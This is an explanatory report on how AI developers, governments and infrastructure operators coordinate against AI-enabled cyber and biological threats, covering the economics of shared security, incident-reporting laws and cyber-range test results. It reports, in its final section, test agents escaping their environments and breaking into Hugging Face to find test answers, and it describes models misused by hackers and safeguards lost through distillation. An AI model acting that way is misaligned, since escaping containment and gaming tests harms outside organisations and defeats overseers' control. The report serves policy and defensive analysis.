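# Coordinating AI developers, governments and critical-infrastructure operators against AI-enabled biological and cyber threats

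## The parties, what each can see, and the threats they face

Coordination against AI-enabled threats means AI developers, governments and operators of critical infrastructure working together to keep people from using AI models to break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and to limit the damage when that fails. Some of this work is older than modern AI. Banks have exchanged warnings about hackers since the late 1990s, and many makers of synthetic DNA were checking their orders well before chatbots were widely used. AI developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), joined much later. They added a new source of information, because they can sometimes watch an attack take shape as a series of requests to a model, though they see much less of what happens afterwards.

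### Critical infrastructure

Operators are the organisations that run critical infrastructure. The US Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines this as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. British officials use "critical national infrastructure" to mean much the same, including hospitals, electricity, water and finance. The UK's infrastructure is a frequent target. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* attributes that count to Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency.

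In the United States the label has practical consequences, since an official "sector" has a lead federal agency and standing arrangements for working with it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for a sector. Its assets must provide a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must stand to gain from the coordination that comes with the label. AI is not a sector, but *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that it passes all four tests. The paper says the President should designate AI a sector because AI companies otherwise lack channels for coordination and information sharing. This slightly overstates the problem, since several developers have voluntary channels to the US government and to one another, though without the formal status.

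### Who sees what

AI developers are the newest source of information about these threats. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had tricked its model Claude into helping with and automating operations against major US companies and critical infrastructure. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, lists this case alongside similar warnings from OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic could see the requests because they passed through its own systems. A developer can't see them when an attacker runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on a private machine.

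Governments consist of several parties that can see different things. Cyber agencies and intelligence services can connect events that look unrelated to the victims. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, a combination no company has. Some government bodies also look inside operators' networks. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which works for the US Department of Energy, sends teams to hunt for intruders and weaknesses in the networks of electricity companies with certain federal grants. INL (2026) summarizes the lessons from two years of these visits for the rest of the energy sector.

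AI security institutes try to find out what a model can do, ideally before its public release. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology. Such institutes know a lot about models' capabilities but fairly little about who is misusing them. Health and biosecurity authorities are in nearly the opposite position, since they learn of a biological attack mainly when people fall ill.

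Two other groups are easy to overlook. Software maintainers are the companies or volunteers who look after a piece of software and write its fixes. Operators depend on them because an operator can rarely repair a program that someone else wrote. Makers of synthetic DNA produce genetic material to order for laboratories, which is a point where a plan on a computer has to be turned into physical material.

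| Party | What it can observe | What it can do | What it cannot know alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Requests to their own models and the accounts behind them | Refuse requests, close accounts, choose who gets a model | What happened on the victim's network; what attackers do with models on their own machines |
| Cyber agencies and intelligence services | Intelligence, victims' reports, patterns across industries | Warn, investigate, help victims | What people ask a private company's model; intrusions that nobody reports |
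| AI security institutes | A model's abilities under test | Measure those abilities, advise governments and developers | How people use the model after release |
| Health and biosecurity authorities | Cases of disease; laboratories under their oversight | Trace outbreaks, set rules, organise treatment | Who is planning an attack before anyone falls ill |
| Operators | Traffic and alarms on their own systems | Install fixes, disconnect machines, restore service | Who is behind an intrusion, and who else faces it |
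| Software maintainers | The code and reports of flaws in it | Write and publish fixes | Who still runs the old version, and who is already exploiting it |
| Makers of synthetic DNA | The sequence and the customer | Ask questions, refuse an order | What the customer bought elsewhere or asked a model |

### What AI adds to an attack

In an intrusion, the attacker usually looks for a way in, exploits a flaw to enter, moves from the first machine to more valuable ones, and copies out the data. Groups with links to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) across this whole sequence, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a US House subcommittee in June. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

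Each of those stages used to take a skilled person's time, which protected small targets. A small water company with outdated software was seldom worth a week of a good hacker's time. Meserole expects that protection to weaken as attackers automate more of the work, and he singles out small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, health care and local government. AI has also let people with little skill into cybercrime. Some criminals now build and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, using a model to write the code.

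AI has not so far changed what attackers want. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judged a fundamental change in their goals unlikely, and an increase in their speed, scale and efficiency highly likely. Defenders can use the same abilities. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that a model that finds flaws efficiently is useful to the people who write software, but that malicious actors can exploit the flaws it finds.

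Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can transfer the stronger model's skills without its safeguards. Once someone releases such a copy openly, he said, attackers need not worry about the model refusing their requests or the developer closing their accounts. His members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but that doesn't affect the technical point.

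In biology, the worry is that AI models could help people with knowledge and planning. A model might explain published research to someone without the training to follow it, or help that person work out why an experiment failed. The person would still have to obtain materials and equipment and do the laboratory work, which is why DNA makers matter here. They have no counterpart on the cyber side. Leading AI developers treat the risk as serious enough for special safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum members' information-sharing agreement covers both biological and cyber threats.

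### The cyber threat in late 2026

When Horne launched the NCSC's annual review on 3 November 2026, he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. He said this was because attackers could now find and use, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that officials pointed to a surge in flaws found by software makers, with the maintainers of the Linux kernel alone patching more than a thousand in a month, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance had issued a similar alert in June.

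The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published three weeks later on 24 November, describes "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. It attributes much of the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software that steers a model through the stages of an intrusion. Security professionals wrote these tools for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to test them. Criminals now pair them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The framework drawing most attention is ARTEX, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

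The NCSC found none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Compared with human attackers who lack the tools, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn at once from failure and cost little to run. They are also noisy and therefore easy to spot, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. However, quieter attacks could be under-represented in what the agency sees, because victims notice and report the noisy ones. The agency also warned that future frameworks might favour stealth.

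The US picture is similar. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns, running since at least October, against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. Earlier that week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The FBI notice uses the abbreviation "SI" because an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

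The FBI wrote "numerous" but named no victims and gave no count of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a short digest of the warning. The digest adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. ARTEX came out as free software in July and was taken down from the code-hosting site GitHub on 8 October. In one count of internet crawl data up to late November, which the digest cites, 7,596 of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels first appeared after the takedown. Researchers and professional testers run some of the panels, but removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop it from spreading.

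All this concerns what attackers are doing with fairly ordinary models. The most direct evidence of what the best models can do is a test that AISI published on 1 December. AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps built it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls and, unlike earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in.

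AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

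The test conditions favoured the models in three ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do. No active defenders were watching the network, which matters a lot if AI attacks are as noisy as the NCSC finds them. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, and the gap between it and its successors is probably the most informative result. Meserole had argued in June that the cyber abilities of frontier models were following a long trend and should have surprised nobody, but AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

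In November, the NCSC described AI attacks as nothing new, but it titled its response to the test *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. These positions are consistent because they concern different models. Attackers in the field mostly have open models, or stolen access to commercial models whose safeguards still hinder them. The test shows the most that models can do without those safeguards. It is uncertain how long attackers' models will remain below that level. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jumps.

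### What the parties can pass to one another

Coordination can move three things between these parties: knowledge, access to tools, and working practice.

Knowledge includes threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps others detect or stop them. Its simplest form is the indicator, a specific trace that a recipient can search for. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and a set of technical fingerprints of ARTEX with its December warning. Any operator can check its own records against them. Knowledge also includes reports of software flaws and the results of tests like AISI's.

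Tools are harder to share, because whoever controls a powerful model has to decide whom to trust with it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both give selected defenders access to advanced models to find and repair weaknesses. In August 2026, more than 100 technology and security companies signed an open letter asking for much more of this. According to Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, they proposed that AI developers provide responsible access to models and help with using them, that security firms make AI defences operators can deploy, and that governments ensure hospitals, water utilities and local authorities get those defences. The signatories include companies that sell such tools, but Meserole also thinks the small operators they mention are the most exposed.

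Working practice covers how an organisation keeps its software up to date, replaces old systems, limits who can reach what, and rehearses its response to an incident. If the NCSC is right about this autumn's attacks, good working practice would have stopped most of them. An indicator is useful to a water company only if someone there has the time to search for it.

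## Why one party's defence depends on the others

Whether a small operator with little time for security is right to spend all of it on its own systems depends on the kind of threat. A threat is *shared* when one party's expected loss depends on what other parties do. A *common* threat also affects many parties, but each party's expected loss is the same whatever the others do. Hail is a common threat to neighbouring farms, because a net over one field does nothing for the next. Fire in a block of flats is a shared threat, because it can spread from one flat to another.

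Cyberattacks can be common or shared threats. Criminals who search the internet for an old flaw and break into every machine that still has it are a common threat, because an owner who installs the fix is safe from that attack even if nobody else does. The threat is shared if the criminals reach a hospital through the connection a supplier uses to service the hospital's medical scanners, since the hospital's loss then depends on the supplier's security. A common threat can become a shared one once somebody learns about it. When attackers use the same internet addresses against a hundred water companies, the first victim could spare many of the others by passing those addresses on, so their losses depend on whether it does.

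### A model with two firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) sets out the standard model of a shared threat, starting with airline luggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had travelled from Malta in a bag that changed planes at Frankfurt and London without being inspected at either airport. An airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in can still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Computer networks have a similar structure, since a hacker who gets into one machine can often reach the rest.

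Suppose two identical firms each decide, without consulting the other, whether to pay c for protection. A direct attack on an unprotected firm succeeds with probability p. Protection stops all direct attacks but does nothing against an attack that comes through the other firm, which succeeds with probability q if that other firm is unprotected. A successful attack by either route costs the firm L, and a second adds no further damage.

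If the other firm is protected, the only danger is a direct attack. An unprotected firm then expects to lose pL, so it should buy protection if c is less than pL. If the other firm is unprotected, a firm that buys protection still expects to lose qL from an indirect attack. Without protection, it expects to lose pL + (1-p)qL, with the factor (1-p) included because the indirect attack matters only if the direct one fails. Protection therefore reduces the expected loss by pL(1-q) and is worth buying only if c is less than that. This amount is smaller than pL because, with probability q, the firm would have suffered the loss anyway.

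Take p = q = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 18. The expected cost to one firm is then as follows.

| | Other firm protects itself | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects itself | 18 | 38 |
| This firm does not | 20 | 36 |

In an example with two neighbouring firms, protection costs each firm 18. It saves a firm 20 if the other is also protected, but only 16 if the other isn't. Once both firms have protection, neither wants to drop it. But if both start without it, neither wants to go first, because protecting alone brings a firm's total cost to 38, compared with 36 for doing nothing. Both situations are stable, even though having no protection costs each firm twice as much as when both are protected.

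Economists call this situation a coordination problem. At a cost of 18, a firm that trusts its neighbour to buy protection wants to buy it too, so meetings and credible pledges may be enough. If protection cost 25, the firms would instead be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by letting the other down whatever the other does. Both would rather pay 25 each than lose 36 each, but either could save 5 by dropping out while the other kept paying. They would then need some penalty or payment as well as pledges. A penalty could help even at 18, since a fine of just over 2 on unprotected firms would make protection the cheaper choice whatever the neighbour did.

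Larger networks are worse. A bomb explodes only once, but an infected computer can infect all the others, and Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one machine shrinks towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. With the numbers above, protection is worth 16 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour and only about 2.7 to a firm with nine. A good outcome is also fragile. If nine firms out of ten have protection and the tenth does not, protection is worth 16 to each of the nine and still costs them 18. (The tenth firm would gain by joining, if it could count on the nine to stay.)

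The same dependence can work in the defenders' favour. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, a more general paper with the same main title, identified the smallest coalition whose decision to invest would lead everyone else to invest too. They found that this is also the cheapest coalition that could have this effect, so a government or industry association with a small subsidy budget should probably spend it on that coalition.

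Kunreuther and Heal kept p and q fixed in the two-firm model, but real protection is imperfect and real attackers choose their targets. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) extends the approach to deliberate attackers. Firms can also talk to each other. According to *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022), most work in this field assumes that each party chooses alone, although in practice parties do secure themselves jointly. The model therefore explains how firms could get stuck in the bad outcome, but not how often they do.

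### The weakest member

How much one careless party matters depends on how everyone's efforts combine. Varian illustrates this in *System Reliability and Free Riding* with the defence of a city. If the wall's strength depends on the sum of the builders' work, total effort matters. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can come over at the lowest point, the smallest effort matters. If there are several walls and only the highest counts, the largest effort matters.

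When the weakest defence determines everyone's safety, the party that gains least per pound spent on defence sets the level for all, because nobody benefits from being better defended than that party. Adding members makes the system less reliable, since a new member might have higher costs than the others. Many connected networks are close to this case. A small clinic with remote access to a regional hospital's records may have much less to lose than the hospital and far fewer IT staff. Beyond some point, the hospital would do better to pay for the clinic's defences than to add to its own.

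AI developers depend on one another in a similar way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that one company's strong safeguards offer limited protection if its competitors release systems that bad actors can exploit, because someone whom a careful developer turns away can go elsewhere. But a careless developer with a weak model does little harm, so the risk depends mainly on the most capable model that an attacker can use freely.

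When the defence is knowledge, one strong contributor may be enough, because a company that figures out how an attack works can tell a thousand others with almost no extra effort. But in Varian's analysis of such cases, the party with the most to gain for its effort does all the work and the others free-ride.

### What firms gain and lose by sharing information

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) studies free-riding between two firms whose security spending produces knowledge useful to both. In the simplest case, knowledge shared by one firm is as good to the other as money spent on its own security. If each firm would spend 10 alone, and each shares half of what it learns, each can spend about 6.7, a third less, and be just as secure, because the other firm's contribution is worth another 3.3.

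Suppose one firm openly stops sharing but continues to receive what the other shares. The other firm now gets no help and returns to spending 10. The firm that stopped gets half the value of that spending, so its own spending falls from 6.7 to 5. Both firms have this incentive, and Gordon and colleagues proved that if each may choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. Even if someone enforces sharing, the firms still spend too little overall, because each ignores the benefit of its spending to the other.

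Sharing knowledge can also leave a firm less secure. Outside the model's simplest case, a firm may cut its own security spending by more than the shared knowledge makes up for. The firm is still better off financially, but the model doesn't count losses to outsiders, which could be larger than the firm's own if it is a hospital or a power company.

Gordon and colleagues had little evidence for the theory. They cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents to a question about security incidents said their company notified no one. Fewer than 10% notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a membership body, usually for one industry, that collects and distributes threat intelligence. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013) argued that the failure to get members to share information had seriously undermined the financial industry's ISAC, and proposed adding an insurance option to membership.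 Both sources are old, and companies could stay silent after an incident out of embarrassment as easily as from free-riding.

Firms do not always free-ride, however. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms competing for customers. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing could leak news of a breach and drive customers away, but it can also raise demand by reassuring customers that the firms are working together on security. If this reassurance is strong enough, sharing by one firm gives the other a reason to share and invest more.

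Close competitors gain more from sharing information than firms with very different products do, because close competitors tend to cut prices against each other and sharing eases that pressure. Large firms also gain more, since the benefit applies to more sales. Firms have less reason to share information that mainly lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then afford to cut its prices. They would share nothing if cooperation put customers off instead of reassuring them.

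AI developers look like fairly good candidates by these tests because they are large and compete closely. But their warnings can also reveal their progress to rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous ability in its own system. If it publishes a warning, defenders can prepare, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has pulled ahead and speed up its own research. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose most when that happens, so they withhold warnings more often than others. Paying laboratories to report leads to more warnings, but it can also make the rival more likely to accelerate after each one. A confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce this effect.

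Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The problem is smaller for reports that criminals have misused an existing model. These reveal much less about a company's research than a warning about an unreleased model, and should be easier to share.

### The argument for organised coordination

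The argument for organising coordination, instead of leaving each party to decide alone, has four premises:

1. Some AI-enabled threats are shared, so one party's loss depends on what others do.
2. No single party has all the knowledge, authority and access needed to deal with them.
3. Parties that decide alone protect themselves and share information less than would be best for all of them together.
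4. Some arrangement can improve on this at a cost below the losses it prevents.

Many organisations share threats because their networks are connected. Developers, governments, operators and software maintainers also have different knowledge and powers.

Given their assumptions, the models above imply that parties do too little by themselves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning to explain why financial firms that use AI agents underinvest in security. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, applies similar reasoning to AI developers. A developer that slows down to restrict a dangerous capability bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the safety benefits go to society at large.

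The shortfall may be mainly in shared information. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who benefits from having many places to attack, because the defender has to spread its effort thinly. That advantage disappears if everything the defender learns in one place helps it to detect attacks in all the others. No single firm sees enough to follow a campaign against a whole industry, so Bono expects firms to spend too much on private defences and too little on pooling what they know. This conclusion about firms extends beyond the model, which covers only one defender with many systems. In attacks like the one on SolarWinds, where intruders reached a supplier's customers by tampering with its software, pooling can help the customers notice what the intruders do next, but it can't stop the tampered software from arriving.

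The most doubtful claim is that some arrangement can do better. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research, finds broad agreement that competition undermines safety precautions. Researchers disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation between developers and states credible and enforceable. An agreement achieves little if it does not constrain the most important decision. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord will not slow the race between AI laboratories, because each can still choose its own research share. That model is about the speed of development, but an agreement to share threat intelligence could fail for the same reason if every member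 remained free to share nothing.

*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up an ISAC for AI, so that each developer can learn about attack patterns that others have observed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also favours a dedicated body, but warns that developers will keep taking part only if it has clear governance and proves its value to them. Gordon and colleagues' analysis supports this concern, because a member can receive information without sharing any.

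### Three objections

One objection is that markets already supply this coordination. Security companies sell threat intelligence gathered from many customers, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement voluntarily. The security expert Alex Stamos has claimed that the private sector does not need a federal clearinghouse, a central body that sorts reports of software flaws and passes them on for repair.

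Markets supply some protection and information sharing, but there are reasons to expect too little of both. In the two-firm case, if the other firm stayed unprotected, a firm's own insurer would take only 16 off the premium for protection that costs 18. A single insurer for both firms could require both to buy protection and give each a discount of 20. Making firms pay for the damage they pass on would also work in principle, but Kunreuther and Heal note that proving where a loss began can be slow and expensive. Gal-Or and Ghose found that competitors share less information when they choose separately than when an industry body chooses for them to maximise their joint profits. Even that body would choose less sharing than is best for society, because it would ignore part of the benefit to customers.

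An industry body, rather than a government, could run the arrangement. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' own association could require screening, and that members could refuse bags from any airline that did not comply. Industry bodies need oversight, since competitors who meet to discuss security could also agree on prices.

A more technical objection is that parties who share a defence also share its flaws. Two defences that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but they could fail together one time in ten if both contain the same flawed component. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this problem for combinations of AI safety techniques, and the problem would apply equally to a hundred operators that all bought the same AI defence tool. The organisation that collects and shares security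 information can also be a weak point. Gal-Or and Ghose recount how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting flaws, and posted the details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

This is a good reason to avoid uniform tools and to limit the most sensitive details to a few people. It is a weaker reason to avoid exchanging warnings, because companies that exchange them can still run different software. However, a mistaken warning could waste everyone's time at once.

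The last objection is that each party would often do better to harden its own systems. Kunreuther and Heal accept this for some threats. A visible burglar alarm protects a house whatever the neighbours do, and prompt patching likewise protects a system against attackers looking for old flaws. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of this autumn's AI-enabled attacks, which suggests that each party can reduce much of the current danger on its own. An operator that hasn't installed last year's fixes should do so before joining a coordination scheme.

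Burglar alarms can protect one house by sending the burglar to another. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) models both this effect and the opposite one, in which one party's security keeps an attack from spreading to others. In the model, when systems were highly interdependent, moderate decentralisation led to significant underinvestment in security, but a high degree of decentralisation could give nearly the best outcome, perhaps because the incentive to push attackers elsewhere offset the incentive to free-ride.

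When one operator improves its defences, attackers may turn to its neighbours, but AI may weaken this side effect because attackers with automated tools can try every operator within reach instead of choosing among them. Hardening would then do less harm to others and deserve more encouragement. A hardened hospital would still be exposed through a careless supplier, and hardening can't help an operator whose software has a flaw that nobody has reported to the maintainer.

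## Sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them

A developer that catches criminals using its model can warn other companies, notify a government or help the victims recover. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), argues that these are separate jobs and need separate arrangements. Information sharing is the ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among several parties. Incident reporting means notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, often because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering.

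| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, often before anything goes wrong | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all the parties | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
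| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | Companies, regulators, oversight bodies | The company's own teams, affected parties, outside specialists |

Suppose a developer notices a group using its model to look for weaknesses in hospital networks. The developer can share information by telling other developers how the group words its requests, which helps most before the group breaks into a hospital's network. If the group breaks in, the hospital may have to report the incident to a government agency within days. Meanwhile, the hospital's technicians respond to the incident by disconnecting the infected machines, and the developer responds by closing the group's accounts.

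### The Forum's reasons for keeping them apart

The Forum mainly worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A developer that tells competitors about a strange test result gets little in return, so even a small legal risk could deter it. The brief gives no example of a company holding back for this reason, but the incentive is plausible.

An agency could receive incident reports and have nobody able to act on them, so the Forum wants governments to add staff and procedures at the same pace as reporting duties. Investigators are also short of suitable methods. The programme of a May workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, includes a talk by James Perry, head of incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike. He argues that traditional methods do not suit AI systems, because these are complex, often keep no logs and leave traces that soon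 disappear.

The Forum's other complaints are about how reporting rules are drafted. A broad definition of an incident can bury serious reports under trivial ones, and a vague one leads companies to report different things. A short deadline can force a company to explain an incident before it understands what happened.

These are reasonable points, but the Forum speaks for companies that would have to file the reports, and narrow definitions and long deadlines would save its members money. Meserole calls it an "industry-supported non-profit", and the Forum states in its slides for the NIST workshop that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

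A well-drafted law could meet most of the objections. If it bases the duty to report on the event itself, regardless of whom the company has told, then telling a competitor creates no new obligation. The disclosure would still be evidence of when the company knew, so companies would still have some reason not to share.

### The case for a duty to report

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026) start from the fact that AI companies know more about their technology than governments do. Companies may not want to disclose serious failures, and under a voluntary system those that do attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. Reports of real incidents could help settle disagreements about how dangerous the models are.

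To address the complaint about deadlines, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice first and a full account later when a quick report would interfere with repairs. For less urgent events, it could send periodic reports, and the law could allow it to combine or anonymize them. Regulators would be able to adjust the definitions as they learn which events matter.

They largely agree with the Forum on capacity. If a report sits in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets almost none of the benefit. They conclude that governments should pass reports on to people who can use them, and criticise state laws that restrict this.

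There is less research on which reporting system works best. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals had conflicting designs and goals, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed which design suits which circumstances.

### What the laws require

According to that paper, only China and the European Union had reporting requirements for general-purpose AI in July 2025. US states have since added their own. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) applies to critical-infrastructure operators, not to AI developers as such.

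| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
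| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The same definition as California's | 72 hours |
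| CIRCIA | Passed in 2022; final rule under White House review | Operators, to CISA | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that it leaves many of the terms vague or undefined. Disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A one-day power cut could be very serious but is hard to call irreversible, so it may not qualify.

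Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to file a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found no information on how OpenAI would report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now has separate parts on detecting incidents, responding to them and reporting them externally.

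California, New York and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically, using four categories. The first three require actual harm. They are death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

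The White House has so far relied on developers' cooperation. In August 2026 it finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release, but developers can decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

CIRCIA sets reporting deadlines in the statute, but operators do not have to meet them until CISA's rule is final. CISA missed the statutory deadline for the rule and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October with its exact scope still open (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The rule was still there on 10 November, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA had added detail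 about attackers' techniques to its existing incident reporting form.

Operators also worry about duplicate reporting, which can leave them less time to stop an attack. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of a panel held by Congress's audit office, describes how a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

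The European and state laws for AI developers have a larger gap, because nearly all their categories of reportable incident require harm to have already happened. If a developer catches a customer seeking help with a biological weapon and closes the account before any harm is done, it probably doesn't have to report anything. Other developers would want to know, since the customer may try them next, but they would have to rely on voluntary sharing to find out.

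### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. Without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test answers.

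| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices models under test reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has detected a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three outside organisations' systems |
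| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the missed warnings |

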